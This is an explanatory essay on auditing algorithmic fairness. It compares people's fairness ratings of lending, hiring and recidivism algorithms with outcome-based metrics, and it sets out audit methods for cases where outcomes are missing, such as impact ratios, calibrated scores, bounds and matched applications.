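Explanation 1 meets the criterion. Explanation 2 makes both lenders look better but doesn't help raters tell them apart. Explanation 3 helps raters rank the lenders correctly, but it still makes the unfair lender look better than it does with no explanation. An experiment can detect that effect only if it includes a group that gets no explanation.

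Schoeffer and Kuehl's proposed experiment includes such a group. Participants would read about people who applied online for a loan and were refused by an automated system. Half would see refusals from a fair algorithm and half from an unfair one, both trained on records of 480 home loan applications. The fair algorithm would approve men and women at equal rates, and the unfair one would decide solely or mostly by gender. Participants who got an explanation would see one of four kinds:

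| Kind of explanation | What it tells the participant |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How each piece of information affected the decision |
| Sensitivity | How much each piece would have to change to reverse the decision |
| Case-based | The most similar case in the training data |
| Demographic | How often people of the same age, gender, income and so on got loans |

Participants would then rate the fairness of the outcomes, the procedure, the treatment of applicants and the information given. The researchers would also check that participants objected to the kind of unfairness built into the study.

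This design would give ratings a proper test because the researchers would know which algorithm was unfair. The 2021 paper proposed the design but reported no results. The test would also be easy, because an algorithm that decides by gender is much more blatantly unfair than a lender with true positive rates of 90% and 70%. The choice of fairness standard matters too, since the improved lender described earlier would count as unfair under demographic parity.

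### When an explanation names the problem

An earlier experiment gives ratings some support. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race as an input. They then trained a second version on data processed to reduce racial bias, and the model's weight on being African American went from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of the 160 participants judged six defendants. For each defendant, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with one of the four kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

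Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern a particular defendant, made these cases stand out more than explanations of how the model worked overall did. For example, one sensitivity explanation told participants that if a defendant called Nolan had been white, the model would have predicted that he was unlikely to reoffend.

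That sentence lowered ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. Participants who trusted machine learning in general gave higher ratings, especially when the explanation covered the whole model. Participants also seemed to find predictions less fair when the explanation was case-based, whichever model had made them, but the evidence for this was weaker.

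So the right explanation can make ratings respond to a real problem. But race changed the prediction in only 23 of roughly 1,000 cases, and the researchers made sure each participant saw two of them. Someone who read six cases at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing none.

To produce the sentence about Nolan, software had to change his race and run the model again, so it had tested whether race affected his prediction before anyone gave a rating. An auditor who can run that test can count how many predictions change without asking anyone for a rating. The count still wouldn't show whether the model wrongly flags more black defendants than white ones, because that depends on who reoffends.

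### Same recommendations, different ratings

A cleaner test keeps the algorithm's decisions the same and changes only the explanation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer. For some participants, it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its recommendation, while others saw no explanation.

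The researchers trained two models. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". They then picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation.

All the mistakes in the AI's recommendations followed gender stereotypes. It labeled three of the four female professors as teachers and three of the four male teachers as professors, but it was right about all three male professors and all three female teachers. In each occupation, the error rate was 75% for one sex and zero for the other. The researchers chose the biographies to produce this pattern, so the figures don't show how accurate the models were in general.

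On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the AI an average fairness rating of 3.53 when it highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when it highlighted gendered ones. The explanation changed the rating by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the gap in error rates stayed at 75 points. By comparison, learning about unequal error rates lowered ratings by only 0.26 standard deviations among the Mechanical Turk workers applying for a "Masters" qualification.

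The raters had grounds for rating the two models differently. The explanations were accurate, and the models did work differently. The questions were also mostly about the AI's "procedures", and it is reasonable to think less of a procedure that infers someone's job from the word "husband". But an auditor would be wrong to treat the higher rating as evidence of smaller disparities.

Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of the experiment, Gallaga reports that highlighting gendered words instead of job-related ones made overrides 4.5 percentage points more likely. But participants who distrusted the AI overrode more of both its correct and its wrong recommendations. Participants' final answers were right 57% to 59% of the time, with no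 significant difference between the three versions.

The explanations affected how unevenly the errors fell on women and men. Without an explanation, participants misclassified 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. This gap of about 19 points fell to 9.7 when the AI highlighted gendered words and grew when it highlighted job-related ones. The gendered-word explanations, which had the lower fairness rating, therefore led to more equal final decisions.

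Participants did not get any better at spotting mistakes. Those who saw gendered words highlighted became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that ratings are a useful guide to the fairness of outcomes only if people should override an AI for using such information. An auditor would need outcome data to know whether that was true.

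### When seeing the bias makes decisions worse

In another experiment, explanations made human decisions less fair. Wang, Liang and Yin (*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*) analysed the bids of 459 people who acted as travel agents and tried to rent homes in New York. They earned more for lower bids, but nothing if they bid below the host's hidden asking price. They saw 21 facts about each listing, including the host's race. Most also saw an estimate of the asking price from an AI model with either strong or weak racial bias. Some of these participants were also shown, in colour, which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Those who saw the colours for the strongly biased model could see that it had lowered its estimate considerably when the host was black.

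To measure fairness, the researchers divided each bid by the client's budget, then subtracted the average for white hosts from the average for black hosts. On a pair of very similar listings, the median result was zero without explanations and −0.036 with them. On a $200 budget, that means a bid about $7 lower for the black host. The difference was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. As expected, using the strongly biased model also made bids less equal.

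The researchers suggest that the explanations may have made the bias look like a genuine pattern in the market. The bias did partly match real asking prices. Even among similar listings, black hosts asked for an average of $135 a night and white hosts $162. Participants also had money at stake in guessing correctly. A loan officer with a profit target might react the same way on learning that an algorithm marks down applicants from group B.

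Participants did not rate the model's fairness, so some may have thought it unfair and followed it anyway. The effect also didn't last. When participants later bid without the AI, there was no significant racial difference in their bids, whichever version they had used.

### Why ignoring a group label need not remove a disparity

A lender that wants better ratings could truthfully tell applicants that its algorithm ignores race and sex. People in the bail surveys rated race as one of the least fair facts to use, and the biography experiment suggests that people see an algorithm as much fairer when it doesn't appear to use gender. But removing race and sex from the algorithm's inputs can leave the disparity in its decisions unchanged.

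Suppose the original lender doesn't record which group applicants belong to and approves everyone who has held the same job for two years. In group A, 54 of the 60 creditworthy applicants meet this condition. In group B, only 28 of the 40 do, perhaps because more people in B work on short contracts. Six applicants in each group who would default also meet it. The numbers of approvals and refusals match the original table, so the true positive rates are still 90% and 70%, even though the lender doesn't know anyone's group.

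Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research on the biographies, which found that models misclassified men and women at different rates even without pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Their own model based on job-related words also made the stereotyped mistakes described above.

Using applicants' group labels can sometimes reduce a disparity. If a short time in a job only weakly predicts whether people in group B will repay, a lender that knows applicants' groups can learn to give it less weight for them, while a lender that ignores group has to treat it as equally informative for everyone. Schoeffer and colleagues point to real cases in which using race or gender left black people or women better off. They also cite evidence that people's views may change once they learn that ignoring such information can harm marginalised groups. An auditor without outcome data can't tell raters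 whether using group labels has this benefit at a particular lender.

Lenders could also give misleading explanations. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) describes work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who persuaded people to trust models that relied on race or gender. Their explanations used more acceptable information that was correlated with those traits. In the lending example, two years in the same job would perfectly "explain" the decisions even if the lender had used group membership instead. Raters who saw only the decisions and the explanation could not tell which one the lender had used.

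### Human reviewers and the right to appeal

Explanations are only one part of how an organisation presents its decisions. In the Toronto experiment, ratings also depended on whether participants thought a person or a machine had made the predictions. Other researchers have tested whether ratings change when a human checks the algorithm or an applicant can appeal.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about a bank's refusal to give Kim a loan. The bank refused the loan in every version, but the researchers varied whether it explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases where the algorithm was unsure, and whether Kim could appeal. Participants rated informational fairness, which concerns the explanation a person gets, and procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reaches its decision.

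Explaining the refusal raised ratings of informational fairness, and a right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. Human checking made no significant difference. Ratings were similar whether the appeal let the refused person provide more information or have a new person decide. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness.

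Kim's loan was refused throughout, and participants could not know whether an appeal would succeed. On a scale from −3 to 3, their rating of how much say Kim had in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, but remained negative. An earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others, which the researchers cite, tested several kinds of appeal and found that none improved perceptions of fairness.

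Human involvement had a much larger effect in a later experiment. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's conclusion alone determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and decided. Fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided, apparently because people thought the civil servant made the process more competent and gave it more integrity.

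The results of the two experiments may differ because the bank employee checked only doubtful cases, while the civil servant decided every one. If so, people respond to how much control the human has. But participants in the later experiment had no evidence that the civil servant wrongly accused fewer owners, or that mistakes were spread more evenly across groups. They also gave slightly higher ratings if they agreed with the city's policy on holiday rentals, which is a separate question from whether the city enforces it fairly.

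### How much to delegate to a machine

People don't simply prefer humans to machines. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about three kinds of government decision: where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where refugees should live. Each participant read about one way of dividing the work between an official and an algorithm, then rated the procedure's fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the result of any decision.

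| Who makes the decision | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm's assessment alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, with no right to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated the two arrangements that combined an official with an algorithm differently, so they noticed how much work the official did. They rated the official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as the official working alone. The highest and lowest fairness ratings differed by 0.56 points, which is more than unequal error rates changed the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings.

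When the researchers controlled for expected accuracy, much of the fairness advantage disappeared for the arrangement in which the official always made their own assessment. People therefore seem to have liked this arrangement largely because they thought it would make fewer mistakes, which is a sensible reason but a prediction that may be wrong. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that statistical models usually predict better than people do, yet participants did not expect the algorithm alone to be more accurate than the official alone. The algorithm alone was still rated less fair after this control, so participants had some other objection to it as well.

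### Fair treatment and poor outcomes

Researchers studied procedural fairness in courts and workplaces long before they studied it in algorithms. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, this research found that people judge a procedure separately from its result. They care whether an authority is neutral, tries to get the facts right, and treats them with dignity and respect. People who think the procedure is fair are more likely to see the authority as legitimate and obey it. In other studies cited by Yurrita and colleagues, people with a strong influence over the process were more likely to accept an unfavourable result as fair.

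Fair procedures can help people accept decisions that go against them. This can be good for society, since courts cannot decide in everyone's favor. But in a 2005 review, Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because authorities can also use it to win acceptance of poor outcomes. A lender could give each of the twelve creditworthy applicants it refused in group B a polite letter, a clear explanation and a conversation with a sympathetic employee. Its fairness ratings might well improve even though all twelve would still be without a loan.

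One reply is that process is itself part of fairness. An applicant has a legitimate complaint if the bank won't say why it refused them or correct a mistake in their file, even if the refusal was right. Raters can often judge process without outcome data, because they can see whether the bank gives reasons or allows appeals. On this view, the participants who rated Kim's bank higher for offering an appeal were correct, because a bank that hears appeals treats its customers better.

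That is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of process, but it doesn't make them a measure of outcomes. Two lenders could follow the same courteous procedure even if only one of them had equal true positive rates. Separate questions about process and outcomes would at least distinguish the two. But one of Schoeffer and Kuehl's example questions about outcomes is whether they are justified given applicants' qualifications. Raters who don't know who would have repaid can only guess at part of the answer.

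A better process can also produce better outcomes, but the auditor has to check the decisions to know whether it did. Suppose the twelve creditworthy applicants whom the lender refused in group B all appeal. If nine of them succeed, the group's true positive rate rises from 70% to 92.5%, and if none does, it stays at 70%. People who know only that the lender allows appeals, as participants did with Kim's bank, would have no reason to rate the two results differently.

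## What can auditors do instead, and what are ratings good for?

An auditor with incomplete outcomes can examine a lender without asking anyone how fair it seems. No method recovers everything that full repayment records would show, and each one needs different information:

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing selection rates | Decisions and group membership | The gap in approval rates | It treats right and wrong refusals alike |
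| Random sample plus model scores | Outcomes for a few people, scores for everyone | The gap in any outcome-based metric | The scores may be wrong even after correction |
| Bounds | Outcomes of approved people and a believable limit on the rest | A range for the gap | The range may be too wide, or the limit wrong |
| Matched applicants | A way to submit test applications | The effect of group membership on otherwise identical people | It misses rules that hurt a group without using group membership |
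| Inferred labels | Case files and a model of the missing or biased labels | The gap according to the model's labels | The model's assumptions may be false |

### Comparing selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, relies on the simplest of these methods. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. For each sex and racial or ethnic category, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the share of candidates selected in that category divided by the share in the most selected category. The law doesn't require the tool to reach a particular ratio.

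The original lender approves 60% of group A and 34% of group B, so B's impact ratio is 57%, which fails the four-fifths rule. The improved lender, which has equal true positive rates, would also fail, with a ratio of 67%. If the original lender approved 26 more people in group B, all of whom will default, it would be a worse lender with a perfect ratio. It would approve 60% of both groups, and its true positive rates would still be 90% and 70%.

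Under New York City's AI rule, an audit may leave a category out of the calculation if it has less than 2% of the data, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The rule also requires ratios for combined categories, such as black women, and these are the most likely to fall below 2%.

Pooling several jobs can hide disparities too. Suppose two jobs each get 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first employer selects 50 from A and 30 from B, and the second selects 30 from A and 50 from B. Each job has an impact ratio of 60%, but the pooled ratio is 100%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling hid disparities in data on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor's algorithms. In the job-by-job analysis, about 26% of applications from black applicants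 and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on their group under US employment law standards.

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described it as in force in August 2026. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but it wouldn't show whether a rejected candidate could have done the job.

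### A few outcomes and many scores

Measuring true positive rates requires outcome data, and a small sample may not be enough. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an example in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* One group makes up 20% of the population, 20% of the people in each group are positive cases, and the groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point, an auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled cases. Only 4% of cases are positives from the smaller group, so even a large sample contains few of them.

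Their method adds information from people whose outcomes are missing but whose model scores are available. If scores were perfectly calibrated, an applicant with a score of 0.8 would count as 80% of a creditworthy person. Real scores often aren't, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to learn a correction for each group:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a·log s + b·log(1 − s)))

Here, s is the model's score, f(s) is the corrected probability, and a, b and c control the shape of the correction. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score stays the same. The method assumes that the groups' corrections are related, so the correction for a group with few labels can use some information from the other groups. It also produces a range of plausible values for the gap.

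Suppose a lender approves 500 people whose corrected probability of being creditworthy averages 80% and refuses 500 whose probability averages 20%. The auditor would expect 400 creditworthy people among those approved and 100 among those refused, for an estimated true positive rate of 80%. If 30% of the refused people were in fact creditworthy, the actual rate would be 73%.

In the researchers' tests, the extra information usually helped a lot. With 200 labelled cases and one type of model, the average error in the estimated true positive rate gap between men and women fell from 16.3 points to 4.3 on income data, and from 10.0 to 1.9 on COMPAS data. On German credit data, however, the error rose from 0.7 points to 1.6. That dataset had only 334 test cases, so the labelled sample already included most of them.

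An estimate from a random labelled sample has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks as the sample grows. But an error in the correction formula can persist no matter how many unlabelled cases the auditor adds. Ji and colleagues also found that their method's ranges tended to become too narrow as the number of labels increased. An auditor with plenty of labels may therefore do better using only the labelled cases.

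The labelled cases also have to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. A lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so a correction learned from those records is a guess when applied to people with lower scores. To get records for them, the lender would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

### Limits on the missing outcomes

If the lender won't do that, the auditor can still calculate a range for the gap in true positive rates. With no assumptions about how many refused applicants would have repaid, the gap could be anywhere from 70 points in favour of group A to 43 points in favour of group B. If the auditor has good reason to believe that between 10% and 25% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the true positive rate is between 84% and 93% in group A and between 63% and 81% in group B. The gap then favours group A,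 but its size is still uncertain, at between 3 and 30 points.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the 10% and 25% figures. They might come from another lender that approves similar people, but that lender's customers could differ in ways the files don't record.

Auditors can get firmer evidence by comparing lenient and strict loan officers. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used such differences between decision-makers to evaluate models with selective labels. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to officers at random. For every 100 applicants from group B, a strict officer approves 34, of whom 28 repay, and a lenient officer approves 60, of whom 36 repay. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike on average, so at least 36 of every 100 applicants to either officer must be creditworthy. The strict officer's true positive rate is therefore at most 28 out of 36, or 78%.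 Calculating this limit doesn't require guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, although small samples would make it uncertain.

### Matched applicants

Outcomes matter less if the auditor wants to know whether a decision-maker treats otherwise identical people differently. In an audit study, researchers send employers invented applications that are alike except for a trait such as age or race. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an audit study in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience, so this is strong evidence of age discrimination.

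An auditor can do the same with an algorithm by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in group membership. This won't detect every disparity. The lender that approves everyone with two years in the same job would treat each pair identically, and its true positive rates would still be 90% for one group and 70% for the other. The auditor could submit pairs that differ in job history as well, but would then need repayment data to know whether the lender was right to use job history.

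Sariola and colleagues used the résumé data to study label bias. They trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might to automate its past decisions. A common remedy for bias is to delete cases from the training data until the groups have equal callback rates. Judged by employers' actual decisions, one model trained this way seemed to favour older applicants slightly, because its false positive rate was 3.1 points higher for them than for younger ones. But employers had discriminated by age in those decisions.

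The researchers could correct the labels because the résumés were matched, so without discrimination the age groups should have had equal callback rates. They estimated how much being younger would have changed each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed some younger applicants' labels from "callback" to "no callback", and some older applicants' labels the other way, until the rates were equal. Measured against the corrected labels, the model's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, so the measured bias had reversed. For a neural network, the difference was 9.5 points.

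An audit study shows roughly how much discrimination the labels contain, but not which labels are wrong. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which labels to change could introduce new bias, and that they had no record of applicants' true quality. They write that they changed labels where age had been decisive, but among older applicants, their printed algorithm selects those for whom being younger would have made the least difference. The reversal is a good reason to distrust fairness figures based on biased decisions, but the exact size of the corrected gap deserves less weight.

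### Labels from a model

Without matched applicants, an auditor can use a statistical model to infer what the labels should have been. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi estimate the probability that each person's fair label is positive, given their file, group and recorded label. The auditor then recalculates the metric with those probabilities. On artificial data with known fair labels, one audited model had a gap in true positive rates of 19.7 points. The measured gap was only 4.1 points with the biased labels and 17.4 with the inferred labels.

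This works so well partly because of a strong assumption that the fair label is independent of group, meaning that the groups have equal base rates. That might be reasonable if differences in arrest records come entirely from policing, but it is false for the lender, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. A method that set both rates at 50% would have to label as creditworthy ten people in B who would default. If the lender had refused all ten, its true positive rate in B would appear to be 56% instead of 70%.

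On real COMPAS data, the inferred labels matched 98% of the recorded ones. Anchlia and Choi take this as a sign that the inferences are reasonable, but a method that corrected no labels would match 100%.

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) infers labels for marketing campaigns. A company wants to send offers to customers who will buy only if they get one, but it can't observe the same customer both with and without an offer. The method therefore uses one model to predict whether customers will buy with an offer and another to predict whether they will buy without one. Suppose a customer gets an offer and buys, and the no-offer model estimates a 30% chance that they would have bought anyway. The estimated benefit of the offer is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If another customer gets no offer and doesn't buy, and the offer model estimates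 a 60% chance that they would have bought with one, the estimated benefit is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The method ranks customers by estimated benefit and labels those at the top as the people who should have received offers.

Half of each comparison is a real observation, but the other half comes from the models that chose the customers. If those models underestimate how group B responds to offers, the company will send group B too few offers, and the new labels will tend to support that choice. The method has much the same weakness as raters who share the algorithm's mistakes.

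### Testing raters before relying on them

An auditor who still wants to use rated labels can check them against a random sample of real outcomes. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants from each group and the same approval and repayment rates as before. It refuses 4,000 people in group A, of whom 600 would have repaid, and 6,600 in group B, of whom 1,200 would have repaid. The auditor knows how many approved applicants repaid, but not how many refused applicants would have.

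Loan officers read all the refused applicants' files and mark 820 people in A and 750 in B as creditworthy. Using their labels, the auditor calculates true positive rates of 87% for A and 79% for B, a gap of only 8 points. The lender then gives loans to 400 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group and waits to see who repays. For simplicity, suppose the samples match the refused populations exactly. The repayment results show that the officers recognised 80% of the creditworthy people in A but only 40% in B, and wrongly marked as creditworthy 10% of the other applicants in A and 5% in B.

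Write R for the number of refused people, M for the number the officers marked as creditworthy, s for the share of creditworthy people they recognised, and f for the share of the others they wrongly marked. The number who would really have repaid is

C = (M − f × R) / (s − f)

This gives (820 − 400)/0.7 = 600 for group A and (750 − 330)/0.35 = 1,200 for group B. The corrected true positive rates are 90% and 70%. The officers and the algorithm may make the same mistakes, but this doesn't affect the calculation because everyone in it was refused.

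The auditor also has to report how far chance in the sample could have moved the result. The approximate 95% margins are:

| How the auditor estimates the gap | Estimated gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' labels, uncorrected | 8 points | Not meaningful, because the labels are biased |
| Officers' labels, corrected for error rates | 20 points | ±10 points |
| Random sample alone | 20 points | ±5 points |
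| Random sample, with refused applicants sorted by officers' labels | 20 points | ±4 points |

The sample alone gives better estimates than the corrected labels. In the sample, 15% of group A and 18% of group B repay, and the auditor can apply these shares to everyone the lender refused. To correct the labels, the auditor has to estimate the officers' error rates from the same sample, which includes only about 73 creditworthy people in group B. The correction then divides by 0.35, which nearly triples any mistake.

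The best use of the labels here is to sort the files. In group B, 64% of the people whom the officers marked as creditworthy would repay, compared with 12% of those they didn't mark. Auditors can estimate each share from the sample and apply it to the matching pile of files, which narrows the margin by one point. That gain probably doesn't justify paying officers to read 10,600 files, but better raters could be worth paying. If they recognised 95% of creditworthy people and wrongly marked only 1% of the others, their labels would narrow the margin as much as making the sample about eight times larger.

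Ratings are also useful before new outcomes arrive. If the auditor measured the officers' error rates last year, the formula could correct this year's labels immediately. The error rates may stay the same when the base rate changes, whereas the share of marked people who repay will change with it. The auditor would still need to check the error rates on a new sample from time to time.

About 670 of the 800 extra borrowers in the sample would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. Sampling 100 people per group instead would lead to about a quarter as many defaults but double the margin of error to about 10 points. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, so an auditor there may have to settle for bounds.

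Direct fairness ratings need a different test because there is no right answer for each case. The auditor could have the panel rate several invented lenders with gaps from 0 to 30 points, using the same kind of information the panel sees for the real lender. If the ratings don't fall as the gaps grow, the real lender's rating can't indicate how large its gap is.

### What ratings can find

Ratings are useful for measuring people's opinions directly. A bank may want to know whether applicants will accept its algorithm, whether they object to its use of parents' income, or whether they think it worse to refuse a good borrower than to approve a bad one. Repayment records don't contain this information. Auditors who survey people about acceptance should also ask what they would do, since participants in the repeated lending experiments kept using a model they rated as unfair.

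People may also think of harms that the auditor hasn't measured. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, cite cases in which ordinary users found flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools. Their study tested how well members of the public could audit 13 government AI systems, including systems for allocating housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students. It had 110 participants according to the abstract, though the demographic breakdown covers 130.

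Participants first had to pass a short test on AI bias and follow an example by "Eric", a fictional social worker. Each then read descriptions of up to three systems. For each system, they rated how risky a mistake would be, suggested what the system might overlook, and identified groups it might harm. They saw no real decisions, so the study tests whether people can anticipate problems rather than detect a disparity.

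On a scale from 1 to 5, the average risk rating was 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. Ratings also rose with the researchers' assessment of how harmful each system could be, but only by 0.14 points for each point on the researchers' five-point scale. The paper calls these assessments "expert-coded", although the research team made them.

In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers had listed as vulnerable, but on average they named only 52% of the listed groups. They usually recognised risks connected with race or national origin, but they named gender in half the cases where it was relevant and parental status in only 29%. If people missed groups independently of one another, a panel of ten would have about a 3% chance of overlooking parental status. People with similar backgrounds probably miss the same things,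 so the real chance would be higher.

The study can't show whether the public finds harms that experts miss. Participants sometimes named groups that weren't on the researchers' list, such as veterans, and the researchers counted these answers as false positives, though some may have been good ideas. The researchers also acknowledge that Eric's example may have encouraged participants to look for social inequality.

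An auditor can still use such answers to decide what to test. If several people worry that a lender penalises parents for time out of work, the auditor can submit matched applications with and without a career break. Job applicants might also notice that every employer rejects them. Suppose two employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, they both reject 25% of the people who apply to both, but if they use identical algorithms, they both reject 50%. The impact ratios could be perfect in either case. Bommasani and colleagues found more of these repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce, but they needed data from many employers to show this.

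### When the metric and the people disagree

If metrics and ratings measure different things, perhaps a system should have to satisfy both. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system must meet two conditions. Its fairness must be formally verifiable from end to end, which makes it accountable, and the people subject to its decisions must judge it fair, which determines whether people trust and accept it. The researchers expect people to judge a system mainly by their own understanding of how it works, which may be wrong, so they want to help people make better-informed judgments.

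The proposal is at an early stage. It has no rule for what to do when the conditions conflict, and it doesn't set a pass mark for ratings. A pass mark would be hard to choose because, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who passed gave much higher ratings than people who failed. With those average ratings and a pass mark of 4 out of 7, a lender whose error rates differed between groups would pass with 4.2 if it approved 80% of applicants, while a lender with similar error rates between groups would fail with 3.9 if it approved 20%.

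Suppose a lender has a reliably measured 20-point gap in true positive rates between groups, but applicants rate the lender as fair. The ratings shouldn't excuse the gap. The applicants may never have seen it, and the creditworthy people the lender refused lose just as much whether or not others notice.

The opposite conflict, where a lender has equal true positive rates but people in group B rate it as unfair, is harder, and the auditor should find out why they do. The raters may believe that the lender refuses creditworthy people in their group more often, in which case it can publish the evidence. They may object to something the metric doesn't cover, such as the use of parents' income or the lack of an appeal, and those can be good reasons to change the system even though the rates are equal. Or they may think the auditor chose the wrong metric, which is a disagreement about values that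 more data won't resolve.

But a low rating shouldn't automatically block a system. In the German pay study, both sexes thought it fair for women to earn less, so a panel with the same views could reject an employer for paying women equally. Blocking a system also leaves its decisions to an alternative, often people who might fail both conditions by a wider margin. It would be better to require the organisation to investigate serious objections and answer them publicly, and to let a regulator or court decide if the dispute continues.

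A lender can't show that its true positive rates are equal when outcomes are missing, so it hasn't met the first condition, even if it has good ratings for the second. The auditor can report the range of possible gaps in those rates alongside the ratings. If the range includes a large gap and group B's applicants complain of wrongful refusals, the lender should have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to measure the gap.
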